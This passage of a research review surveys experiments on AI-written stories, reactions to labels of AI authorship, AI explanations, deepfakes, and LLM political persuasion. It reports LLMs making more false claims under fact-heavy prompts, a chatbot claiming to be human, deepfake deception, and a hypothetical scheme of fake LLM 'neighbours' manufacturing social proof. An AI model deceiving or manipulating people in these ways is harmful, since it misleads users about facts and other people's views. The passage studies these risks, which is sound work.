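More recent results on enjoyment favour AI. Raffloer and Green, cited by Appel and colleagues, found that people enjoyed romance and science fiction stories by AI more than stories by graduate students. In 2026 Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, published a larger experiment, with 1,682 participants, in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. Il Foglio's *The stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement.

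In this study, the AI stories also did better on absorption, the one measure on which Appel and colleagues had found them worse. The results may differ because ChatGPT improved between the studies, or because the Villanova result depends on only six stories, no matter how many people read them.

Suppose that some short stories are simply better than others, so that their average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 (where 1 is the standard deviation of individual readers' ratings). Even if people and ChatGPT wrote equally well in general, the averages for three stories from each would then typically differ by about

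0.3 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.25

just because of which stories the researchers happened to pick. That is larger than the gap in absorption that Appel and colleagues found. With 100 stories from each source, the figure drops to 0.04. More readers would not help, because they would only measure the same six stories more precisely.

Sears and Weisberg have good evidence that readers liked the three ChatGPT stories better than the three human ones, and weaker evidence about AI fiction in general. They asked readers about quality and engagement, so we don't know whether the stories changed anyone's mind. If Rahmani and colleagues are right that the main advantage of stories is that people are willing to sit through them, a better-liked story could still matter a good deal, because it would reach more people even if it were no more persuasive to each of them.

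### Telling human and AI stories apart

Sears and Weisberg then gave about 900 other people a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which was which. Il Foglio reports that 39 percent of answers were correct in one test and 52 percent in the other. If guessing would have produced 50 percent, 39 percent is too low to be explained by chance with several hundred people. Many readers may have made the same wrong assumption about AI writing, for example that it must be the clumsier of the two.

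The abstract of *Bot or not*, a preprint with the same design and slightly fewer participants, reports that self-described experts on AI did better at this task, but self-described experts on fiction did not. Appel and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. Overall, their readers were not significantly more inclined to suspect AI behind ChatGPT's stories than behind the students' (4.52 against 4.23 on a seven-point scale), but heavy users of chatbots noticed a difference that light users did not.

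Even people who read for a living may struggle to recognize AI writing. Digital Trends reports that in 2026 online readers accused three of the five winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection tool supported the accusation, but a check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

People who suspect that a work is by AI tend to like it less. In the German study, readers who thought a story was by AI said they were less absorbed, enjoyed it less and thought the author much less skilled. But they gave their opinion about AI only after rating the story, so some may have suspected AI because the story had bored them.

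### What changes when readers know

Researchers must keep the text the same to separate the effect of knowing that an AI wrote a story from the effect of the writing itself. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) did so in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, a study from before ChatGPT appeared that used only stories by human authors. They told some readers that a story was by an AI system and others that the same story was by a writer called Mika J. Baker.

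In their first experiment, 325 German-speaking participants read about a couple saying a final goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Those who believed that an AI system had written the story scored 4.35 for absorption on the seven-point scale, and the others scored 4.91. This difference of 0.45 standard deviations is about twice the gap that Appel and colleagues later found between students' stories and ChatGPT's, so the supposed author mattered more than the actual one in this research.

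The second experiment, with 489 Americans, produced the same effect of 0.45 for stories about everyday life. For science fiction, the effect was 0.17 and not statistically significant. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers think an AI system is better qualified to write about robots than about a family dinner. People who viewed AI favourably reacted to the label about as strongly as people who did not.

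The way the researchers handled the label probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life. Participants in the AI groups read a passage about AI and algorithms just before the story, while the introduction of the human author was much shorter. In the first experiment, Messingschlager and Appel also excluded 71 of their 423 recruits for failing to recall the supposed author correctly. This was a sensible way to study how knowing the author affects readers, but people who scroll past a small notice may never learn that a story is labelled as AI-written.

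Green and Brock had found that it made little difference whether readers thought a story was fact or fiction. Readers apparently care less about whether the events happened than about whether a human is telling them. Beliefs about the author also affect how people read single sentences. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which people found identical metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them than when they thought a computer program had. This fits Asch's point about Jefferson and Lenin that changing the author can change what the words mean.

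Chu and Liu also varied who readers thought had written a story, and unlike Messingschlager and Appel they measured beliefs. Readers who thought that AI had written the story were less absorbed, raised more objections and agreed less with its message, whoever had really written it. This gives some support to Irene Tracey's reply to Harari at Davos that people would value a machine's words less than a person's. But this only helps readers who know that AI wrote the story, and most readers in these experiments could not tell by themselves.

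The label affects what people do with a story less than how they rate it. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked GPT-4 for a short story in the style of the American writer Jason Brown and gave the first half to 654 people. Half of them knew that AI had written it, and the rest believed that it was by Brown. Those who knew rated it lower. Participants could then get the ending by giving up part of their fee or by typing out text for the researchers. Both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of money and time. In the earlier German experiment, too, the label had no detectable effect on how willing people were to share the story, although few wanted to share it.

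Sears and Weisberg found that readers rated a story only about 3 percent higher when they believed a person had written it. This difference was smaller than the advantage of the ChatGPT stories, so a ChatGPT story correctly labelled as AI-written could still do slightly better than a human one. The direction of the effect is well established, though. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* covers a series of sixteen experiments on it with 27,491 participants.

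Researchers often call this penalty a bias, which seems fair for fiction, since the story is the same whoever wrote it. It is less fair for stories that readers take as testimony. If a charity's LLM made up the Harrises, a reader who finds this out has good reason to give their story less weight, because she no longer has any evidence that such a family exists.

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), an AI system wrote stories based on real community members' comments, and participants learned afterwards that the stories were by AI. Some were indifferent and others were strongly concerned. One now saw the stories "as examples instead of real parent experiences", which is about the right adjustment. Labels raise different problems on political arguments, where readers can check the reasons for themselves.

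### Stories about the reader's own life

An LLM can write a different story for every reader, with that reader as the main character, whereas a campaigner can print only so many versions of the Harris leaflet. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that helps people write such stories. A participant first answers questions about her life. The system uses her answers to write the beginning of an event, predict how it would affect her, and plan a plot. She then writes the story herself, and whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore.

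In one experiment, 1,007 Americans took part in a study of science funding. Those who used the system wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same general issue, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt to the participant's own life and how much she supported policies against it. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations:

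| Issue and measure | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness were almost the same for both issues, but the effects on support were very different. A researcher who had measured only closeness would have expected the two stories to be equally persuasive.

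The result for satellites is large, more than twice the 0.24 that Rahmani and colleagues found for the average film or broadcast drama. For science funding, the comparison with the expert's story makes the personal story look more persuasive than it was, because the expert's story apparently did not persuade its readers. Subtracting one column from the other puts them about 0.06 standard deviations below people who had written about celebrities and other unrelated things.

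Prior knowledge may partly explain the difference between the issues. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among people who knew more, it had almost no effect. This fits the history of mass media, where the stories with the largest effects had little competition. The evidence on satellites is less clear. Effects were again larger among people who knew little, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with unrelated writing.

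Absorption doesn't seem to explain much of this. Analysing both experiments together, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the system influenced attitudes mainly by making the risk feel closer, and that it increased absorption only through that sense of closeness. But they did not assign closeness at random, so people who already leaned towards the policy may have reported both more closeness and more support.

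The experiments also don't show how much of the effect is due to AI. The personal story had a different plot from the expert's, was about the participant, and required them to write for about six minutes. For science funding, the expert's story was about a girl whom researchers had cured of cancer, so one group read about a benefit of research while the other wrote about a harm from cutting its funding. A patient human interviewer might have got the same result, though at far greater cost.

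Whether this is manipulation depends on what people take from it. Someone who writes about a 14-month wait may discover how badly it would disrupt her work and family, which leaves her better informed. But she starts from the premise that the cuts have caused the delay, and she isn't asked to consider how likely that is. She may end up supporting the grants because she now overestimates the danger. Researchers could check for this by asking participants how likely they think the cuts are to cause such a delay.

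Each of these stories has an audience of one person, so it is not a shared narrative and creates no common knowledge. The stories are relevant to Harari's argument that AI systems will use what they know about individual people, but barely relevant to his argument about myths.

### Explanations and decisions

An LLM can also explain an AI system's advice with a short causal story. Suppose a teacher's software predicts that a boy will pass his course. The explanation might be that he has never failed a class, studies several hours a week, and has good reason to work because he hopes to go to university. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. Its "narrative" explanations are simply written in ordinary prose, so they have less of a plot than the Harris story.

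Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions of one kind. Some judged from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course, and others judged whether a person had earned more than a certain income. The participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, gave their own answer, and then learned whether it was right. A quarter saw the prediction alone. The rest also read an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

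The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. They led people to follow the AI system more often, but the increase over showing the prediction alone was statistically significant only for the neutral explanation. The extremely persuasive style did no better than the milder ones and seemed to slow people down, perhaps because its exaggerations put them off.

An analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance suggests why people followed a fairly accurate adviser more often without becoming more accurate themselves. Participants were better at noticing wrong predictions when they saw no explanations. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. For example, an AI system might be right in 14 cases out of 20. If explanations persuade a participant to follow it in one of those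 14 cases and in one of the other 6, she gains one correct answer and loses another.

Like Barron and Fries's investors, the participants already had the facts, and the explanation only suggested how to interpret them. An LLM can explain a wrong prediction about as fluently as a right one, so fluency is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. No one was trying to deceive the participants, and the neutral explanations contained no obvious tricks. If the unplanned analysis is right, these explanations still made people worse at judging when to trust the system, which is close to what El-Sayed and colleagues mean by harm to the quality of a decision.

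Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by David Martens and others, in which general users found prose explanations more convincing than technical ones about nine times out of ten. The prose also helped them understand how the AI system had reached its prediction, but it did not change how often they agreed with the prediction.

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues had only 40 people per group for each task, so the experiment could have missed a small change in accuracy. The participants also read fixed texts and could not argue back, so the results may not apply to conversations with AI persuaders.

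### Pictures and symbols

AI-made pictures can attract attention. In a 2025 article, Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey compared AI-made and human-made marketing images. In a field test with more than 173,000 showings of an advertisement, an AI-made banner drew up to 50 percent more clicks than a human-made stock photograph. Clicking is an action, but it takes very little effort, and these were ordinary commercial pictures without national or religious symbols.

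In 2021 Tom Dobber and colleagues published a Dutch experiment with a deepfake, a video in which software makes a real person appear to say something they never said. In this one, a Christian Democrat politician seemed to joke about the crucifixion of Christ. Among the 278 participants, those who saw the video thought less of the politician than a control group did, but no less of his party. The Christians whom the video was meant to offend thought less of the party too. The theory of symbolic politics predicts this kind of split between groups, although the result for those Christians comes from a small subgroup.

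The reference to the crucifixion made the joke offensive, and AI made it look as if the politician had told it. A viewer who thinks less of him is responding reasonably to something she falsely believes he said. The experiment therefore demonstrates deception aided by a religious symbol, but it does not show that the symbol itself bypassed anyone's judgement or that an AI system chose it better than a hostile campaigner would have.

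An image generator could invent a scene that joins the symbol to the thing people are judging, rather than adding a flag to the corner of a page. For example, it could depict an old soldier in his medals waiting for a carer who never comes. Such a picture might influence people more than the photographed flags did in the Many Labs project. Researchers could test this by comparing it with a picture of the same man without his medals, and with a human illustrator's version.

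## Experiments on which appeals make AI persuasive

Most readers in those experiments received a finished story or picture, whereas a chatbot can choose its appeals during a conversation. It might tell a voter about a family like the Harrises, argue from her values, mention that most people in her town agree, or cite figures. Researchers can compare these appeals by giving the same LLM different instructions.

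*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

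A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 3 points more. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

### Facts compared with stories, norms and values

An LLM's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, the written instruction it receives beforehand. For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues chose one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy:

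| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build compelling narratives | At most +1.37 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | At most +1.37 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in Parliament | At most +1.37 |
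| Free mixture | Use any of the other strategies, or none | At most +1.37 |
| Moral reframing | Argue from the audience's core values | Significantly worse |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views at length before arguing | Significantly worse |

The models moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points with the basic prompt and 10.60 points with the information prompt. The second-best strategy beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, so stories and norms can have added no more than that. A model that could mix stories with facts was also less persuasive than one that concentrated on facts.

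Moral reframing had looked promising in experiments with human-written arguments, but the people who wrote them knew whether they were addressing liberals or conservatives. An LLM without that information had to guess a stranger's values from a few typed messages. Deep canvassing may have failed because a model that spends half of a nine-minute conversation listening has less time to argue. Both explanations are guesses, and Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion about these strategies to how current AI carries them out.

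### How much the facts explain

The researchers think the information prompt worked by raising information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, about eight extra claims would account for the information prompt's whole advantage.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims may also write more or sound more expert. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the data were compatible with any value from 0.09 to 0.99.

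Another of their results suggests that facts only partly explain the persuasion. They trained an AI system, called a reward model, to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade the participant most, and had the chatbot send that reply. For the open-source LLMs, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that increase. The rest must have come from something else in the replies, perhaps better stories or just clearer arguments.

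The models were also less accurate when they made more factual claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. A second AI system, which could search the web, rated 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims as accurate with the information prompt and 78 percent with the other prompts. By a rough calculation from these figures, participants saw about twice as many accurate claims and at least four times as many inaccurate ones with the information prompt.

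The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one LLM to make things up, and it was no more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

An appeal to facts can still be manipulative, because although it gives people something to assess, nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. If participants examined the evidence and found it good, the model persuaded them rationally wherever the evidence was true. If they assumed that anyone who knows so many facts must be right, the model exploited a mental shortcut. Researchers could distinguish the two by having an LLM recite true but irrelevant facts, which should persuade only people who use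 the shortcut.

The advantage of facts also varies from model to model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information prompt in an experiment with 12,988 participants on two American issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured how far each LLM raised the share of people who took its side:

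| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

Only the drop for GPT-4.1 is clearly too large to be easily explained by chance. This drop is surprising because two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were most persuasive with this prompt in the British experiments. Perhaps people had already heard most of the facts about these two familiar issues. Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for facts on either issue, so the British result does not apply to all AI persuasion.

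### Why "tell a story" is a weak test

The British experiments leave open whether AI systems gain much from shared stories, because the storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives, neither of which has to be shared. A model arguing for the home-care tax could follow this prompt by inventing the Harrises, without mentioning the war.

An LLM also has no personal experience to share, such as having a father with dementia. The consent form had told participants that they might be talking with an AI model, so they had little reason to believe anything it said about its own life. In the canvassing experiments by Kalla and Broockman, by contrast, both the canvasser and the voter told true stories about themselves.

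The chat format didn't suit stories either. Green and Brock's readers became absorbed in a text they could read from beginning to end. Someone in a chat has to stop every minute or so to type a reply, and the model has to respond to it to keep the conversation going. These interruptions may disrupt a plot more than they disrupt a list of facts.

A shared narrative can also persuade without being told if a detail brings it to mind, as the ration book does in the Harris leaflet. Such details could have appeared under any of the eight prompts, including the one that asked for facts. Suppose a model arguing for more spending on care mentions that Britain opened its National Health Service in July 1948, while bread was still rationed. That is true, and a fact-checker would count it as information, but it also evokes a story about a poor and exhausted country that looked after its people anyway.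 If facts of this kind persuade partly through the story, the comparison between prompts misattributes that part of the effect to information density.

Averaging over 707 positions makes the effect of a shared narrative even harder to detect. Few of the positions can have had a well-known national story attached, so even a large effect on those few would barely change the average. Every participant also talked to the LLM alone, so no story could create the common knowledge that Chwe thinks symbols depend on.

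### Fitting the message to a person or a culture

An LLM might choose better stories and values if it knew more about its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest included the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it in the prompt. In the other two, they trained either the LLM or the reward model on conversations that came with this information and personal details such as age, education, party and political knowledge. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

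A small study can easily miss a gain this small. The interval of about 0.2 points either side came from more than 90,000 conversations. With 3,000, it would be about √30 times as wide, or 1.2 points either side, and would include zero. This may be why results from smaller studies conflict on whether personalisation works. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which AI-written arguments moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and personalised messages did no better than a single generic one.

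In the same trials, interactive chats were no more persuasive than the generic message. Sample size is a less convincing explanation here, because the 3-point advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation should show up even in a much smaller experiment. The results may differ because the models used the conversation differently. PsyPost reports that one technique in the trials, motivational interviewing, was often the least effective. In it, the persuader mostly helps people examine their own reasons, which, as in deep canvassing, leaves less room for the persuader's own evidence.

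The personal details in the British experiments did not include participants' religion, region, ethnic background or the stories they had grown up with. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about Guilbeault and colleagues' suggestion that an AI system can draw on its knowledge of many cultures to find the right approach for each. A message adapted to a culture differs from a personalised one because everyone in the group can receive and recognise the same message.

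To test cultural adaptation, researchers would need to separate a story's familiarity from its quality. Suppose an LLM writes two appeals for home care with the same facts. One sets them beside the British home front, and the other beside the Finnish families who took in evacuees from Karelia during the same war. British and Finnish participants each read one of the two, and the invented results are as follows:

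| Participants | Effect of the home-front story | Effect of the Karelian story |
|---|---:|---:|
| British | 10 points | 7 points |
| Finnish | 6 points | 7 points |

The familiar story has an advantage of 3 points in Britain and 1 point in Finland. If the home-front story is better written, that raises the British figure and lowers the Finnish one by the same amount, so the average, 2 points, is the effect of familiarity. Judging by the precision of the British experiments, about 4,000 participants would be enough to measure this effect to within about a point.

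### Who seems to be speaking, and who seems to agree

A group cue can also come from the apparent speaker. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told some American participants that they would debate with DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, and others that they would debate with ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese one. All 403 participants actually talked with GPT-4o, which argued against their views on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

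The conversations changed opinions substantially in every group. The system's supposed nationality made no detectable difference to how much opinions changed, and it didn't affect how often participants objected or conceded a point. Before the conversation, people had less trust in the Chinese system's intentions and character, though not in its competence. Those who had an inflated and defensive pride in their nation changed their minds less, but they resisted the Chinese and American systems equally.

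With about 200 people per label, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but Liu and colleagues ran statistical tests for this possibility, and the results largely supported the conclusion that the label didn't matter. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, because they excluded 40 people who couldn't remember what they had read earlier in the experiment. However, the label was a fairly weak cue. It identified where the system came from, but GPT-4o did not argue from Chinese or American history, and neither topic set the two countries against each other. The name Zhenghe, which will remind many Chinese readers of a famous admiral, probably meant nothing to most of these Americans.

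It is sensible to judge an argument by its reasons, whoever makes it, but less so when the argument depends on facts one can't check, and LLMs use many such facts. In earlier experiments, people reacted more strongly to labels on stories than to labels on arguments, becoming less absorbed when they thought a machine was the author. They may care more about the source of a story than that of an argument, but the experiments differed in their labels as well as in the kind of text.

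AI systems can also act as other members of a group. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI persuader. Most of them had a companion in the chat, a second AI agent called Yuu, which was sceptical at first. Yuu was persuaded halfway through in two versions of the chat and remained sceptical in a third. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

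Sasaki and Inaba measured attitudes on a five-point scale and compared the versions with one another. Their figures imply the following differences from a conversation with the persuader alone:

| Companion | Difference in attitude change |
|---|---:|
| Yuu came round, after a friendly chat | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Yuu came round, with no chat beforehand | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Yuu never came round, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

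The clearest result is that a companion who holds out makes the persuader less effective. The persuader was more effective when the companion gave in than when the companion held out, but not reliably more effective than with no companion. When the companion, Yuu, gave in, the friendly chat increased attitude change. But the chat was about sleep, exercise or cleaning, so it may have made people more open to healthier habits as well as making them like Yuu.

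Participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each point, and their acceptance jumped when Yuu began to agree. Part of this jump was a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had kept their acceptance below that of people with no companion. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation and had practised rating an agent's acceptance before it, so many may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

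The earlier robot experiments that Sasaki and Inaba review also had mixed results. One team found no significant conformity when robots gave wrong answers in front of a person, while another found that people conformed to a group of robots. In a third study, children went along with the robots, but adults tended to resist.

Yuu was openly an artificial agent, and its agreement gave no evidence of what other people in Japan thought. A dishonest organiser could instead put Mrs Khan, the tenant who feared that her neighbours would not join the rent strike, into a group chat with twenty "neighbours" who were all LLMs. This would give her false evidence that the others were ready to act, exploiting her reasonable habit of watching what other people do before taking a risk.

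### From opinions to actions

The evidence so far has been about opinions and intentions, but Mrs Khan's decision is about an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked with an LLM for about seven minutes about one of eight petitions or, in the control group, a neutral topic. To count as having signed, they then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and submit the form.

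In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the organisation behind it 8 pence more on average from a small bonus. In the second, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Some of them come close to the appeals that people make with symbols, such as stirring up emotion or "identity labelling", which means telling someone that she is the kind of person who supports such causes. All eight worked:

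| Strategy | Effect on signing, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Any mixture of the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a small commitment first, then a larger one | 20.6 |
| Emotion, identity labelling, the prospect of regret, or information about the impact of signing | Each between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. In the first experiment, it had also produced much more support than other prompts but no more signatures. The British finding about facts and opinions therefore held for newer models, despite Chen and colleagues' results, but it did not extend to action.

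Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. With only eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this result alone is weak evidence. The first experiment, with 15 combinations of model and prompt, gave a correlation of 0.05. These correlations compare conditions, not people, so they don't show that those who changed their minds failed to sign.

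The strategies differed little in their effects, which suggests that they had something important in common. In every persuasive conversation, an LLM discussed the petition for several minutes and urged the participant to sign, while the control group talked about something else. Much of the effect may therefore come from a sustained personal request, whatever its style. Hackenburg and colleagues can rule out that the models ignored their instructions. For example, people who had talked with an LLM using identity labelling reported the feelings about identity that the strategy was meant to produce, but the strategy didn't lead to many more signatures than the others did.

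The participants were also paid to take part, which gave them a reason to stay and listen. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that so much attention would be easy to get elsewhere. Signing a petition is a real action, but a small one compared with withholding rent and risking eviction.

An unplanned analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and actions differed. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not yet support the petition, and the effect on signing among those who already did. Facts might persuade an opponent who still won't sign, while a supporter may need a push rather than new facts. National and religious symbols tend to mean most to people who already belong to the group, so an experiment that measures only average opinion may miss much of their effect. If Ang is right, *The Birth of a Nation* had a far more serious effect of this kind, drawing men into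 the Klan without detectably changing how counties voted.

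## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The experiments on policies and petitions compared LLMs with control groups or with one another, so they don't show whether a capable person would have done as well. Other researchers have given people and LLMs the same persuasive task and similar audiences. In most of these experiments until 2025, people and LLMs were about equally persuasive. Newer LLMs have been clearly more persuasive than people, most likely because they write more and faster.

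### The early draws

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run for Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the same topic.

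In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with the main points of articles on six topics. One of these points was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Each person read articles on two of the topics and judged the other four without reading anything, and the answers given without reading served as the control.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with its main point |
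|---|---:|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

With almost no human help, GPT-3 came within 4 percentage points of working propagandists, and a little editing made the difference too small to detect. The last row overstates GPT-3's performance, because Goldstein and colleagues chose GPT-3's best articles using the same answers that they then reported. An article could therefore be chosen by luck, and the propagandists had only one article per topic. The original propaganda was also a low standard, since fewer than four in ten readers found it trustworthy and it contained typing and grammar mistakes.

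*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons from 7 studies, with 17,422 participants. The comparisons included tests of GPT-3's propaganda and of the ChatGPT stories from Chu and Liu's study. On average, LLMs were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. That average difference would be half a point on the imaginary rating of the home-care tax.

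Chance would not explain about three quarters of the variation among the results, so LLMs probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation depended on the model, the subject and whether people could reply to the LLM. None of these made a clear difference by itself. A formula combining all three seemed to explain most of the variation, but a formula with six adjustable numbers can fit 12 results rather easily. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and Hölbling and colleagues warn against relying on the formula.

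The pooled estimate also describes systems that are now old. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two results were based only on people's ratings of how persuasive a message was. Such ratings rarely match how much a message changes minds, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

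The pool included experiments by Chen and colleagues that came close to comparing a human story with an AI's arguments. Some of the 5,198 American participants watched a three-minute video supporting lower college fees, in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier work. Other participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Drawing on training for canvassers, the researchers instructed it to listen, build rapport and answer objections.

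On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, a little over half their original size. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be a person or admitted to being an AI. A good true story from someone with first-hand experience was about as effective as a short chat with an LLM, but the story was a video and the chat was text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from that of the medium. When Chen and colleagues instead used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, on three issues, the advertisements did very slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

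*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders, this time in Hebrew. The 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy before and after either reading the views of another person or GPT-4, or chatting with one of them on Telegram. People who chatted with GPT-4 changed 19 percent of their answers, compared with 24 percent for those who chatted with another person. With only 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. A second LLM shortened GPT-4's messages and rewrote them in the user's style, which looks more important in light of later results.

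In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on college fees with newer models, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive. A campaign video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the four LLMs raised it by 20.3 points on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. However, the new chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment with campaign advertisements, so they may have been more persuasive because they wrote more, not because they were more capable.

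### A contest with well-prepared people

Most human persuaders in the early studies had no special skill, or appeared in a video and couldn't reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a much better chance in the four experiments reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

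In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or one of six recent LLMs, and participants weren't told which. The LLMs had instructions to lead with information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 comparison of strategies. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People in the control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

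| Human persuaders | Selection, pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 online workers; £12 an hour and a £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants; £24 an hour | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm; £140 an hour and a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
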